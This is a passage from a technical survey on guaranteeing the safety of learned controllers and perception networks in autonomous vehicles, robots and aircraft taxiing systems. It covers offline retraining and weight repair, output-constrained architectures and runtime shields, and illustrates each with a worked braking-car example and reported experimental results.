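Kabra and colleagues use the same idea to check whether CESAR has found the largest invariant. They build up a set of states from which the controller cannot stay safe. If that set and the invariant together cover every possible state, no larger invariant exists. Working backwards one decision at a time may never complete this proof, because a system that is certain to fail can take arbitrarily long to do so. For the train, they avoid the problem by proving that braking is always the safest command, so if braking cannot keep the train safe, no other command can.

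### The weakest assumption on a perception network

So far the restricted outputs have been commands. If the learned component is a perception network, engineers need to know which estimates are safe, which depends on how the controller uses them. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive the safe estimates from a model of the controller and the vehicle, without modelling the camera or the network. They look for the *weakest assumption*, which rules out every sequence of estimates that can lead to a violation and no others.

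They describe the controller and the vehicle as a finite diagram of states connected by labelled arrows. Some labels stand for the vehicle's true position and others for the network's estimates. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Add an error state that the system enters when it violates the safety property, and hide all labels that the assumption will not mention.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a hidden step or a change in the vehicle's true position can lead from a state to the error state, treat that state as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the step.
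3. Merge states that the remaining labels cannot tell apart. If any of the merged states is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Add arrows for sequences that never occur in the model, leading to a state with no restrictions.
5. Delete the error state and every arrow into it.

The remaining diagram contains the permitted sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that when the diagram includes both true positions and estimates, the modelled system is safe if and only if its perception component satisfies the assumption.

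For the braking car with its old threshold of 18 m, the assumption would require a reading of at most 18 m whenever the true distance is between 10 m and 20 m. A perfectly accurate reading of 19 m would break this rule, which means that the controller needs correcting. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore first check that the system is safe with perfect perception. With the new threshold, the reading must be at most 22 m at these distances, which is always true for a network with errors of up to 2 m.

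#### Results for TaxiNet

The method was tested on TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system, with two requirements: the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The smallest model divides both the aircraft's position and its heading into left, centre and right.

The resulting assumption allows harmless errors. If the aircraft is on the right and heading further right, it has to turn left. The network is then allowed to report that the aircraft is in the centre but heading right, or on the right but heading straight, because the controller turns left in both cases.

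The assumptions are also small. With three position intervals, the model has 99 states and the assumption has seven. With 101 intervals, the network has 303 possible outputs, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Computing this assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop.

These sizes are for assumptions that mention only the estimates, since an aircraft that uses a network to find its position does not know its true position. Leaving out the true position makes the assumption stricter, and in some systems it would permit no sequence of estimates at all. Leaving it out works for TaxiNet because the model has no wind or other disturbance. The starting position and the commands so far determine exactly where the aircraft is, so the assumption can track it. On a real taxiway, a gust could make the tracked position wrong.

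To find out how restrictive the assumption is, Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to measure how often the network gives each estimate in each position. In one set of measurements, when the aircraft was on the left, the network estimated that it was in the centre 68% of the time. They then modelled a monitor that aborts the run whenever the network breaks the assumption. The modelled aircraft never violated either requirement, but the probability of an abort approached 1 as the runs became longer. This probability rose much more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks tested.

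The version that includes true positions is more useful during development, when engineers know where the aircraft was in each image. It yields separate rules for each position, like the one about turning left, and a network that follows all of them satisfies the assumption. Developers could train a network to give any harmless estimate rather than only the correct one. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave this training for future work, but their industrial partner was already using the rules to write requirements for the network.

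### Choosing a method

| Method | What engineers must know | How permissive the set is | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control envelope with ModelPlex | Equations of motion, with limits on braking and reaction time | As large as the envelope they can prove, sometimes the largest possible | Expert proof work or costly algebra, followed by a cheap check at run time |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion | Depends on the shape chosen for B | The solver's work, which grows with the number of variables and the size of the controller |
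| Backward reachable set | The result of every command in every state | The largest possible if the model is finite | The number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Weakest assumption | A finite model of the controller and the vehicle | The largest possible for the signals it mentions | The number of states in the model |

None of these methods needs to examine the weights of a perception network, but all rely on the model of the vehicle. Suppose a wet road reduces the braking car's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s². The car then needs 12.5 m to stop, so it may coast only when the true distance is at least 22.5 m, which requires a reading of at least 24.5 m. The 22 m threshold is no longer safe, even though the controller and the network are the same.

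The envelope is the easiest of the four to adapt to such a change. Prebet and colleagues keep quantities such as braking strength and reaction time as symbols in their proofs, so engineers can insert new values without repeating them. A set computed for particular numbers, such as a grid of unsafe cells, must be recomputed.

Engineers can also prove an envelope safe for the weakest braking they expect. Prebet and colleagues do this in their highway model, where the car's braking may vary but never falls below a stated minimum. The car then stays safe on a wet road without detecting that the road is wet, but it brakes earlier than necessary on a dry one.

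## Restricting outputs before deployment: retraining, repair and constrained architectures

Once engineers know which outputs are safe, they still have to make the component respect that limit. If the braking car's controller were hand-written, they could raise the threshold from 18 m to 22 m by editing one line, but a trained network has no single line that sets the threshold.

Engineers can retrain the network with its failures added to the training data, edit its weights directly, or build it so that it cannot produce a forbidden output. Each is an *offline restriction*, a change made before deployment to keep the component's outputs inside the allowed set. They differ most in whether their guarantees hold at a few inputs, over a region, or everywhere.

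### Retraining on counterexamples

In retraining, engineers train the network and then search for inputs on which it violates the safety property. They label these inputs correctly, add them to the training data and train again, repeating this until the search finds no more violations.

Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, applied this loop to networks inside databases and operating systems. One of them is a database index, which receives a key, such as a customer number, and predicts the position of the matching record in a sorted table. The database then searches near that position, so the prediction must be at most ε places off. For every key between two neighbouring stored keys, K₁ and K₂, the specification is:

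position(K₁) − ε ≤ network(key) ≤ position(K₂) + ε

A verifier checks this for all possible keys, including those that are not in the table, and returns any that violate it.

The correct label is easy to find here because the neighbouring keys show where a missing key belongs. For a perception network in a simulator, the simulator stores the correct label. Labels for controllers are harder to choose, because a controller that decides how hard to brake may have a range of safe commands and the engineers have to pick one. If the network learned from a human expert, new labels may mean collecting more data from that expert, as Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) point out in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*.

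Engineers can also add a penalty for violations to the training objective instead of adding counterexamples to the data. Wei and colleagues tried both methods on an index for 145,000 keys. Adding counterexamples produced a verified network in four hours, while training with the penalty had not produced one after 24. This is a single comparison, and the network has very few inputs, which makes it relatively easy to search for counterexamples.

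Their system, Ouroboros, speeds up the loop by drawing extra examples from the specification and by rejecting obviously flawed networks before the slow verification step. It produced verified networks for five applications, on average 2.8 times as fast as the plain loop. Wei and colleagues report test accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks on all five.

### Why corrected examples are not enough

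If the braking car's engineers add readings of 19, 20 and 21 m to the training data, all labelled "brake", the retrained network can brake at all three and still coast at 20.5 m. Training reduces errors on the examples, but no finite set of examples determines what a network does between them.

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, set rules for the outputs of several prediction tasks and replaced every training label that broke a rule with the nearest one that obeyed it. Although the training labels then contained no violations, the networks broke the rules on more than half of the test examples in the hardest artificial task. The rules in the artificial tasks were random and often conflicted with the natural pattern in the data, so they may have been harder to learn than a realistic safety limit.

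Adding examples can also disrupt the network's behaviour on other inputs, as happened when TaxiNet's developers added images of the runway crossing. Any guarantee therefore requires a verifier that checks the final network over the whole region of interest.

Ouroboros also supports *probabilistic specifications*, which require the network to be safe on a given share of its inputs. The verifier adds up the volume of the input space it has proved safe and, by default, treats all inputs as equally likely. The braking car's original controller would pass a 95% specification under this default because, over readings from 0 to 100 m, it gives a forbidden command only between 18 and 22 m, which is 4% of the range. Yet one run in five ended in a crash, because a car approaching an obstacle has to pass through those distances.

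### Verification during training: Trainify

Verifying a finished network is slow because its output can change at any point in a continuous space. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues) avoids this by dividing the state space into boxes and giving the network the lower and upper limits of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box.

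Trainify is designed for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each round has three stages:

1. The network trains on the boxes.
2. For each box, the tool looks up the network's action and uses the equations of motion to compute the range of possible next states. Every box that overlaps this range counts as a possible successor. The result is a finite diagram, which an ordinary model checker can examine.
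3. If a property fails, the tool splits the boxes where it failed, and training resumes.

Suppose the braking car has exact readings and one box covers all distances from 15 to 25 m. If the network coasts in this box, a car at 15 m will have only 5 m left, so the model checker reports a failure. The tool then splits the box at 20 m, and the network can learn to brake in the nearer half and coast in the farther one. But if the network had learned to brake throughout the original box, the check would have succeeded, the tool would not have split the box, and the car would have kept braking up to 5 m too early.

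The ranges in the second stage are slightly too large, so some reported failures are spurious. Jin and colleagues split the boxes without trying to identify these failures, which adds rounds of training. To limit the number of boxes, they split only the quantities that appear in the property. For the mountain car, whose goal is a position, the tool divides position more finely but does not change how velocity is divided.

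The evaluation of Trainify covered 16 combinations of network and property across six standard control tasks. Trainify verified all 16, and simulations found no violations. For conventionally trained networks, the separate verifier Verisig 2.0 proved eight cases, reached no verdict on two and did not support the properties in the other six. Simulations of these networks found violations in three of the 16 cases. The comparison shows that Trainify can handle more kinds of property, but Verisig 2.0's eight unproved cases do not mean that half of the conventional networks were unsafe.

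The networks trained with Trainify performed about as well as the others. Their average reward was higher in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and slightly lower in two. Small random errors in the state affected them less, since a slightly wrong state often falls in the same box as the true one.

Verification time hardly depends on the size of the network, because the tool runs the network only once per box. For the larger mountain-car network, a check took 29 seconds on average, compared with 3,709 seconds for Verisig on the conventional version. The number of boxes affects the time much more. Each check for the task of balancing a pole on a cart took 3,266 seconds, and Jin and colleagues recommend simple boxes only for systems with few dimensions. The method also needs exact equations of motion, so its proofs apply only to the modelled system.

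### Repairing the weights

Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, including where it was already safe. *Repair* starts from the existing weights, θ, and looks for the closest weights, θ′, that satisfy the property:

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖, subject to: network(x; θ′) is an allowed output for every x in X

The causal repair by Lu and colleagues replaces the network with a table and edits its entries, whereas weight repair keeps the network and changes its weights. The guarantee covers only the inputs in the chosen set X, so if X contains only known counterexamples, it doesn't extend to any other input.

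The braking car's one-ReLU controller makes the difference visible. Its output is max(0, *w* × reading + *b*), with *w* = 1 and *b* = −18, and the car coasts when the output is above zero. The smallest changes to *w* and *b* are:

| What the repair must fix | *w* | *b* | Car coasts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 1 | −18 | 18 m |
| The reading of 21 m | 0.857 | −18.007 | 21 m |
| All readings up to 22 m | 0.819 | −18.008 | 22 m |

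Only the repair over the whole range removes the danger.

The smallest change in weights may still cause a large change in behaviour. At a reading of 100 m, the last repair lowers the output from 82 to about 64. This is harmless if the output only decides between coasting and braking, but not if it sets a speed. Changing *b* to −22 and leaving *w* alone would also move the threshold to 22 m, but lower the output by only 4 at long distances. By the measure in the formula, though, that change is 22 times as large as the last repair.

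#### Safe-by-Repair

In a deep network, most weights affect the output for many inputs, so a local correction can undo safe behaviour elsewhere. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, use a special type of ReLU network, the *two-level lattice*, in which this effect is easier to control. The network contains a list of affine functions, arranged in groups. For each group it takes the smallest value, and its output is the largest of these:

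output(x) = max over groups *j* of (min over *i* in group *j* of (wᵢ · x + bᵢ))

For any input, one affine function determines the network's output, and that function's weights appear directly in the network. Engineers can therefore find the function responsible for a counterexample and change only that function.

The change may also affect which function the network selects. Suppose one group contains functions with values 3 and 5 at the counterexample, and another contains a single function with value 1. The network outputs the larger of the two group minimums, 3 and 1, so the output is 3. If safety requires an output of at most 0, the engineers can lower the 3 to 0, but the network then outputs the 1 from the other group, which is still unsafe.

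Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore solve two optimisation problems in turn. The *local* problem finds the smallest change to the responsible function that corrects the counterexample. The *global* problem finds the smallest change to the other functions that keeps the corrected function selected. To be selected, the corrected function must have the lowest value in its own group, and every other group must contain at least one function with a value no higher. Both problems are convex, so standard solvers can find the best solution efficiently.

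The repair must also preserve an earlier proof that the system is safe for *T* steps from a given set of starting states. Santa Cruz and colleagues ensure this by limiting how far the system can move in that time. If β bounds the first step and L bounds how fast later steps can grow, the total movement is at most

β × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ)

Both β and L increase with the size of the network's weights. The optimisation keeps the weights small enough for this total to stay below the distance between the starting states and the unsafe region. These conditions are stricter than necessary, so the algorithm may report that it cannot repair a network even when a repair exists.

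The only test used a simulated car moving at 0.3 m/s, with a controller that set its turning rate. The researchers corrupted 25 of the 1,850 training examples so that the car would steer into a forbidden region. They then repaired the controller for a counterexample that started 1 mm from the region's boundary. The two optimisations took 1.9 and 6.5 seconds, and in a 50-step simulation from the same starting point, the car with the repaired controller stayed out of the region.

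This test provides little evidence about whether the repair preserves the earlier proof. The starting states in that proof were 3.25 m from the forbidden region, and the guarantee covered seven steps of 0.01 seconds each. The car travels about 2 cm in that time, so no controller could have broken the guarantee. The repair also increased the size of the network's weights from 6.5 to 11.0, and Santa Cruz and colleagues do not measure how well the car steered elsewhere.

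#### Repair with a predictive model

Sometimes the safety limit applies to the consequences of an output. A robot's speed command, for instance, is dangerous only if it leads to a collision. SARP, a method by Majd and colleagues, repairs the controller using a second network that predicts these consequences. It can change every layer and works with any network whose output varies smoothly enough for ordinary training.

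They write each limit as a function *g* that must not exceed zero, so max(0, *g*) is the size of a violation. The repair then minimises

distance from the original outputs + λ × violation + (μ/2) × violation²

summed over the training examples. After each round, the algorithm increases the weights λ and μ, so violations become more and more expensive. It stops when the repaired controller satisfies the limits on every training example, according to the predictive network. This is a guarantee at points, and it is only as good as the predictions. Majd and colleagues suggest running a verifier over a wider region afterwards and adding any violations to the training data.

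In their first test, a simulated robot had to reach rooms in a hospital without hitting anything. The researchers steered it by joystick for half an hour to collect demonstrations, then let it wander for three hours to train the collision predictor. Across 200 test journeys, the repair raised the share that reached the goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of moments at which the robot kept at least 0.3 m from every obstacle from 74.4% to 97.8%. The robot was still within 0.3 m of an obstacle about 2.2% of the time, even though the algorithm had removed every predicted collision from the training examples.

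Two reinforcement-learning methods with built-in safety constraints kept their distance slightly more often than SARP, 97.2% to 99.8% of the time. But with three hours of training, they reached the goal in only 72% to 78% of journeys. After 18 to 30 hours, they reached it in 90% to 97% and were safe at more than 99% of moments. SARP's main advantage is therefore that it needs less training, which matters for robots that could injure someone while learning. Its success rate depended heavily on the collision predictor. When the predictor's accuracy was below 96%, fewer than 90% of journeys succeeded, although the share of safe moments stayed above 94%.

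The second test used a motorised ankle for people who have lost a lower leg. Majd and colleagues limited either the predicted pressure under the heel or the speed of the ankle's movement. On recorded data, the repair corrected at least 99% of the unsafe examples, but it increased the controller's errors in already safe situations by 2% to 30%, depending on the version. During real walking, the pressure and speed stayed within their limits, but the test included only one person.

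### Architectures that cannot produce a forbidden output

Instead of correcting a network's outputs after training, engineers can build the limit into its last layer. If the output is one number that must lie between *l* and *u*, the layer can take any number *z* from the rest of the network and compute

output = l + (u − l) × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Since σ(z) is between 0 and 1, the output always lies between *l* and *u*. This is called *saturation*, because very large positive or negative values of *z* push the output towards a limit. Cutting off values outside the range would also enforce these limits, but ordinary training would then get no signal from outputs that had been cut off.

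Fixed limits are too crude for most control problems because the allowed set depends on the situation, so the layer needs new limits at every step. Suppose the braking car chooses a deceleration of up to 5 m/s² and holds it for one second. At 10 m/s, it must brake at 2 m/s² or more to be able to stop in time if the obstacle is 15.4 m away, but it does not have to brake yet if the obstacle is 20 m away.

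Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, call their design for this ConstraintNet. It receives the limits, *s*, as an additional input and works for any convex polytope, which can be described by its corners v₁(s), …, v_M(s). The earlier layers produce one number for each corner. A *softmax* function turns these numbers into positive weights p₁, …, p_M that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners:

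output = p₁ × v₁(s) + … + p_M × v_M(s)

A weighted average of the corners of a convex shape always lies inside it. The guarantee therefore holds for every input, whatever the network learns, so no verifier is needed. With two corners, the formula reduces to saturating a single number. The earlier layers also receive *s*, because otherwise the same *z* would lead to different outputs whenever the limits changed.

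One of Brosowsky and colleagues' applications is a cruise control that follows another car. The lower limit on acceleration comes from an industry standard. The upper limit is the largest acceleration that still lets the car brake later without getting too close. To calculate it, they assume that the car in front keeps its present acceleration. The layer guarantees only that the output stays within the limits it receives, so if the driver in front suddenly brakes hard, the upper limit was too high and the network may have produced an unsafe output.

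A later version under the same title, by Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues (2021), reports improved performance on this task and on locating eyes and noses in photographs. Training takes almost no extra computation. During reinforcement learning, the limits also prevent collisions, so training runs do not have to stop early.

The method becomes impractical when the shape has too many corners. A 30-dimensional box has 60 faces but over a billion corners. If the limits on each output are independent, ConstraintNet can treat them separately. For other shapes, *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks* (2023) presents a layer that works directly with inequalities. For *n* outputs and *m* linear constraints, the layer's computing time is proportional to *n* × *m*.

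Non-convex shapes cause a different problem. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes straight into it. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes MultiPlexNet, whose output layer has a separate transformation for each alternative, so the network can select one instead of averaging them.

#### Building the check into the network: SMLE

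ConstraintNet needs another program to supply the limits. Francobaldi and Lombardi combine a special architecture with weight repair so that the finished network does not need one. They consider rules of the form "if the input satisfies Q, the output satisfies R". For the braking car, Q could be "the reading is at most 22 m" and R "the output is at most zero", where a positive output means coasting.

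Their network, SMLE, has three parts. A main network of any size turns the input x into a list of numbers. Two much simpler functions compute a lower and an upper bound for each number, and the network clips any value that falls outside. An affine output layer turns the clipped values into the final output:

output = A × clip(main(x), lower(x), upper(x)) + c

A verifier can ignore the main network because clipping keeps its values between the bounds. It only has to search for an input that satisfies Q and values within the bounds that together make the output break R. If none exist, the rule holds for every input. This check takes polynomial time if the two bounds are linear and the rule consists of linear inequalities.

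Suppose the main part of the braking car's network produces one number, clipped to between −100 and reading − 18, and the output layer passes it on unchanged. At a reading of 22 m, the clipped value could be as high as 4, which would make the car coast. Changing *c* from 0 to −4 prevents coasting at all readings up to 22 m, whatever the main part produces. The counterexample may be spurious, since the main part might never produce a 4 at that reading. The change would then be unnecessary and could make the car brake more often.

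After each ordinary training step, the procedure looks for the counterexample that would require the largest shift in the output and makes the smallest change to A and c that corrects it. At the end of training, it repeats the search and correction until no counterexample remains or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. The guarantee holds only if this final stage eliminates all counterexamples. It did for every network in the study, but Francobaldi and Lombardi have not proved that it always will. The guarantee also does not cover rounding errors.

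They tested SMLE on artificial prediction tasks, time-series forecasting and labelling examples with several categories. Its outputs never broke a rule. Its accuracy was usually close to that of the other methods and sometimes better, though slightly lower overall. It took about twice as long as an ordinary network to produce an output. None of the tasks involved controlling a machine, so its effect on a closed loop is still unknown.

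### Guarantees and measured results

| Method | Networks covered | Where the guarantee holds | Safety | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (Wei and colleagues) | Small networks within reach of a verifier | The specified region, once the verifier accepts | Verified networks for five applications | Comparable test accuracy |
| Trainify (Jin and colleagues) | Any controller that can take boxes as input, in systems with few dimensions | All runs of the modelled system | Violations in 3 of 16 cases with ordinary training, none with Trainify | Reward equal or higher in 8 of 10 comparisons |
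| Safe-by-Repair (Santa Cruz and colleagues) | Two-level lattice networks | One counterexample, plus a verified set for a fixed time | Car avoids the forbidden region from the counterexample | No measurement |
| SARP (Majd and colleagues) | Any differentiable network | Training examples, according to the predictive model | Safe moments rose from 74.4% to 97.8% | Goals reached rose from 68.7% to 98.1% |
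| ConstraintNet (Brosowsky and colleagues) | Most networks, with a new last layer | Every input, for the limits supplied | Outputs outside the limits are impossible | Improved on two tasks |
| SMLE (Francobaldi and Lombardi) | Networks with a clipped layer and an affine output | Every input, if the final correction succeeds | Violations on over half of examples at worst with corrected labels, none with SMLE | Slightly lower accuracy |

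Trainify and Safe-by-Repair prove properties of the closed loop. Safe-by-Repair's proof covers a fixed number of steps from a given set of starting states. A guarantee about outputs alone, such as ConstraintNet's, makes the car safe only if the engineers have worked out the set of allowed outputs correctly.

### Speed against flexibility

Engineers could leave the network unchanged and add an *override rule*, code that replaces any forbidden output. Wei and colleagues give three reasons for building the restriction into the network instead.

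Their strongest argument for computer systems is speed. Developers replace a conventional database index with a network because the network is faster and needs less memory, and an extra check on every output can cancel this advantage. The SMLE results support this argument in the worst case. When Francobaldi and Lombardi instead corrected a network's outputs one by one, the rules held, but each output took up to about 8,000 times as long on the hardest labelling problems, which required a search through many combinations of labels. A check for the braking car would need only one comparison.

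Wei and colleagues also argue that an override rule can become inconsistent with the network when developers update one and forget the other. Their remaining objection is that some requirements do not concern individual outputs. For example, no single scheduling decision violates the requirement that a scheduler never leave a job waiting forever, and monotonicity compares the outputs for two inputs. Ouroboros can verify monotonicity, but none of its three types of specification covers the waiting job, so that example counts against Ouroboros as well as override rules.

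The main argument against restricting outputs before deployment is that a fixed network cannot adapt its limits. On a wet road, the braking car needs a threshold of 24.5 m instead of 22 m. Engineers can change one number in an override rule, but they would have to retrain the network and verify it again, unless they had trained it for wet roads from the start. They could also add braking strength to the network's inputs, but this would enlarge the space the verifier has to cover.

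ConstraintNet avoids retraining because it receives new limits at every step. But another program has to compute those limits while the system runs, which brings back some of the runtime computation that Wei and colleagues want to avoid. A database index has little time for this, but the braking car has more because it makes only one decision a second.

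## Restricting outputs at run time: replacing, projecting and masking

An *online restriction* leaves the trained component unchanged and checks its outputs while the system runs. The module that checks them is called a *filter* or, in many papers, a *shield*. At each step, the filter receives the current state, or an estimate of it, and the component's proposed output. If the output is in the allowed set for that state, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a simple backup controller's command, the nearest allowed value, or the component's next choice.

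### One state, three answers

Take the version of the braking car that chooses a deceleration of up to 5 m/s² once a second. As before, it is travelling at 10 m/s, 15.4 m from the obstacle, and must brake at 2 m/s² or more. If it slows at rate *a* for that second and then brakes fully, it needs this many metres to stop:

20 − 2.5a + 0.1a²

The network outputs 1 m/s², which would need 17.6 m. For masking, suppose the network can output only 0, 1, 3 or 5 m/s², and ranks them, from best to worst, as 1, 0, 3, 5.

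| Design | What it needs | Deceleration returned | Room to spare if the car then brakes fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A fallback controller | 5 m/s² | 5.4 m |
| Projection | An allowed set, preferably convex | 2 m/s² | None |
| Masking | A ranked list of actions | 3 m/s² | 2 m |

All three answers are safe. Replacement brakes much harder than necessary, while projection uses up the whole margin and forces the car to brake fully a second later.

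### Replacement: Simplex and VeriPhy

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without risking the machine it controlled. It pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. A decision module switches control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Sha's 2001 account gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a backup that used the well-tested control laws of the 747.

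The safety proof covers only the fallback and the switch, so the complex controller can be a neural network of any size. For the braking car, the fallback is full braking, and the switch checks whether full braking would still work one second later.

A gentler fallback would make interventions less abrupt, but the filter would have to intervene earlier. A fallback that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the car could coast only if it had at least 30 m left.

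A proof about equations may not cover the program in the car, which rounds numbers and may contain bugs. VeriPhy, which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues published in 2018, closes this gap. It starts from a control envelope with a proof in differential dynamic logic and uses ModelPlex to derive the checks. It then translates the checks and the fallback into machine code in a series of steps, each with its own proof. The code represents every measured value as an interval, and a command passes only if it is safe for all values in the interval. Rounding can therefore cause unnecessary interventions but cannot let a forbidden command through.

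VeriPhy also compares the car's measured movement with the model. If the two disagree, the proof no longer covers what happens next.

### Projection with a barrier constraint

A projection filter changes the proposed command as little as possible. Aaron Ames and colleagues introduced the most common version in 2014, with cruise control as their example. If B is a barrier function and u_net is the network's command, the filter solves this problem at every step:

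minimise ‖u − u_net‖², subject to: ∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≤ −γB(x), with u within the machine's limits

B is negative inside the safe region, so the right-hand side is positive there and B may rise. The closer the system comes to the boundary, the more slowly B may rise, and at the boundary it may not rise. The constant γ determines how early the restriction takes effect. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, the constraint is also linear in the command. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which standard solvers can usually solve within one control step.

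With the barrier function B = v²/8 − d from earlier, the braking car at 15.4 m has B = −2.9, and the constraint becomes:

10 × (1 − a/4) ≤ 2.9γ

For γ = 1, the filter returns 2.84 m/s², which is more cautious than the exact limit of 2 m/s². For γ = 2, it returns 1.68 m/s². That would be safe if the filter recalculated the command continuously, but the car holds it for a second and would then need 16.1 m to stop. Engineers who use the standard constraint therefore need short time steps or a version of the constraint that covers the whole step.

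The allowed set should be convex so that the nearest allowed output is unique. If the set is not convex, as when a car can pass an obstacle on either side, the nearest safe path may switch from left to right after a tiny change in the measurements. The filter also chooses the numerically closest output, which may not serve the purpose of the original command. For example, if the controller commands a lane change but the filter lets the car steer only a third as sharply as commanded, the car could end up driving between two lanes.

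### Masking and Justified Speculative Control

Many networks trained by reinforcement learning give each action a score that estimates the reward it will bring. A masking filter removes the forbidden actions and picks the remaining action with the highest score. In the example above, 3 m/s² and 5 m/s² were both safe, and the filter picked 3 m/s² because the network had scored it higher.

*Justified Speculative Control*, which Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published in 2018, applies the mask during training as well as afterwards. The learning system tries only actions that pass the ModelPlex check, so the safety proof covers the mistakes it makes while learning. It also learns to rank actions under the same restriction that will apply later. A network trained without the mask may have had little training on its second or third choice, so its scores for those actions may be unreliable.

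If the measured movement stops matching the model, the method lifts the mask and lets the system try any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the proof then gives no grounds for preferring the actions the mask allowed. This is debatable for a car, since braking is often sensible even if the model is slightly wrong.

The list must contain a safe action in every state the system can reach. If the car could brake only at 0, 1 or 3 m/s², it would have no safe action at 13 m, where it needs to brake at more than 3 m/s². The engineers must therefore compute the safe region for the actions on the list, which may be smaller than the region for the car's full range of braking.

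### Generating a fallback from the network

Full braking is an obvious fallback for a car, but other machines need a carefully designed one. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) generate the fallback automatically by searching for a short program that imitates the network and is simple enough to prove safe.

The user supplies a template. For a pendulum that a motor holds upright, with angle η and angular speed ω, the template is:

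command = θ₁η + θ₂ω

The procedure fills in θ₁ and θ₂ as follows:

1. Pick a starting state that no program covers yet, and take a region around it, at first large enough to contain all starting states.
2. Run the program in simulation and compare its commands with the network's. Adjust θ₁ and θ₂ by random search to bring the two closer, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state.
3. Look for a barrier function, in the form of a polynomial, that proves the program safe from every starting state in the region.
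4. If the solver finds none, halve the region and return to step 2. Otherwise, keep the program with its barrier function and return to step 1.

The procedure ends when the proofs cover all starting states. The fallback then consists of several small programs and a condition that selects one whose proof covers the current state. For an oscillator with position *x* and speed *y*, the first program was 0.39*x* − 1.41*y*. Its proof did not cover some starting states, such as *x* = 2.249 and *y* = 2. Starting from that state, the procedure found a second program, 0.88*x* − 2.34*y*, and the two proofs together covered all starting states.

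A counterexample in this loop is only a starting state without a proof of safety, so it may not lead to a failure. The procedure could also run forever, though it finished for every system in the main experiment.

While the system runs, the filter predicts the state that the network's command would produce 0.01 seconds later. If the barrier function is at or below zero in that state, the filter passes the network's command. Otherwise, it uses the program's command.

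#### Tests on 15 systems

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 variables, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. In seven of them, the network never failed and the filter never intervened. In the other eight, the network failed between 8 and 371 times without the filter and never with it. Five of those eight show the range:

| System | Failures without the filter | Interventions | Extra computing time |
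|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% |
| Line of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with 18 variables | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

Even in the last case, the filter changed fewer than 2% of the commands. The line of eight cars needed many interventions per failure because the network repeated its unsafe command after each correction. For the oscillator, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary because the large penalty for unsafe states had made the program too cautious.

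The paper's introduction puts the extra computing time at less than a few percent, but it exceeded 5% in eight of the 15 systems. The intervention counts are also uncertain. The pendulum's filter intervened 65 times in the main experiment but 40,542 times in a separate test of different polynomial degrees, even though both counts are for degree 4. The paper does not explain the difference.

That separate test also shows a trade-off in the choice of polynomial degree. For the self-driving car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by 4% but increased the extra computing time from about 7% to 27%. The tool found no proof within two hours for the pendulum with degree 2 or for the line of eight cars with degree 8.

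The network with the filter usually settled into a steady state much sooner than the program alone. For the pole on a cart, it took 681 steps instead of 1,913. This supports keeping the network instead of using the program all the time. The paper doesn't give settling times for the network without the filter, so how much the interventions delay settling is unknown.

Engineers can also build a new filter for an existing network instead of retraining it. A network trained on the original pendulum failed 77 times on one that was 0.3 kg heavier. A new fallback prevented these failures and took 581 seconds to generate, whereas training a network of this size took at least 1,500 seconds.

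The proofs use a simplified model that assumes the system's rate of change is constant within each time step of a hundredth of a second. They don't cover the error this introduces or anything that happens during a step.

### When the filter cannot see the true state

The filters described so far know the state they are protecting. A car with a camera has only the network's estimate, and nothing on board can compare that estimate with the truth. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four indirect signs of an error:

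- disagreement with another sensor
- a conflict with physics or other background knowledge
- inconsistent results from one image to the next
- unusual activity inside the network

A network's confidence is not a reliable sign that its output is correct. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network reported a digit with a probability of at least 95%.

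A monitor can detect unusual activity by recording which neurons are active for each training image and rejecting any new image whose pattern differs too much from all the recorded ones. This detects unfamiliar images but can miss the network's errors on familiar ones.

#### Run-time guards on TaxiNet

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a guard of this kind for TaxiNet, an experimental system for taxiing aircraft. They ran TaxiNet's neural network on 5,554 test images and trained a decision tree to detect, from the activity of the network's neurons, when an estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One of the resulting rules, which sets conditions on seven neurons, matched 755 images, and the network's estimates were wrong for all of them.

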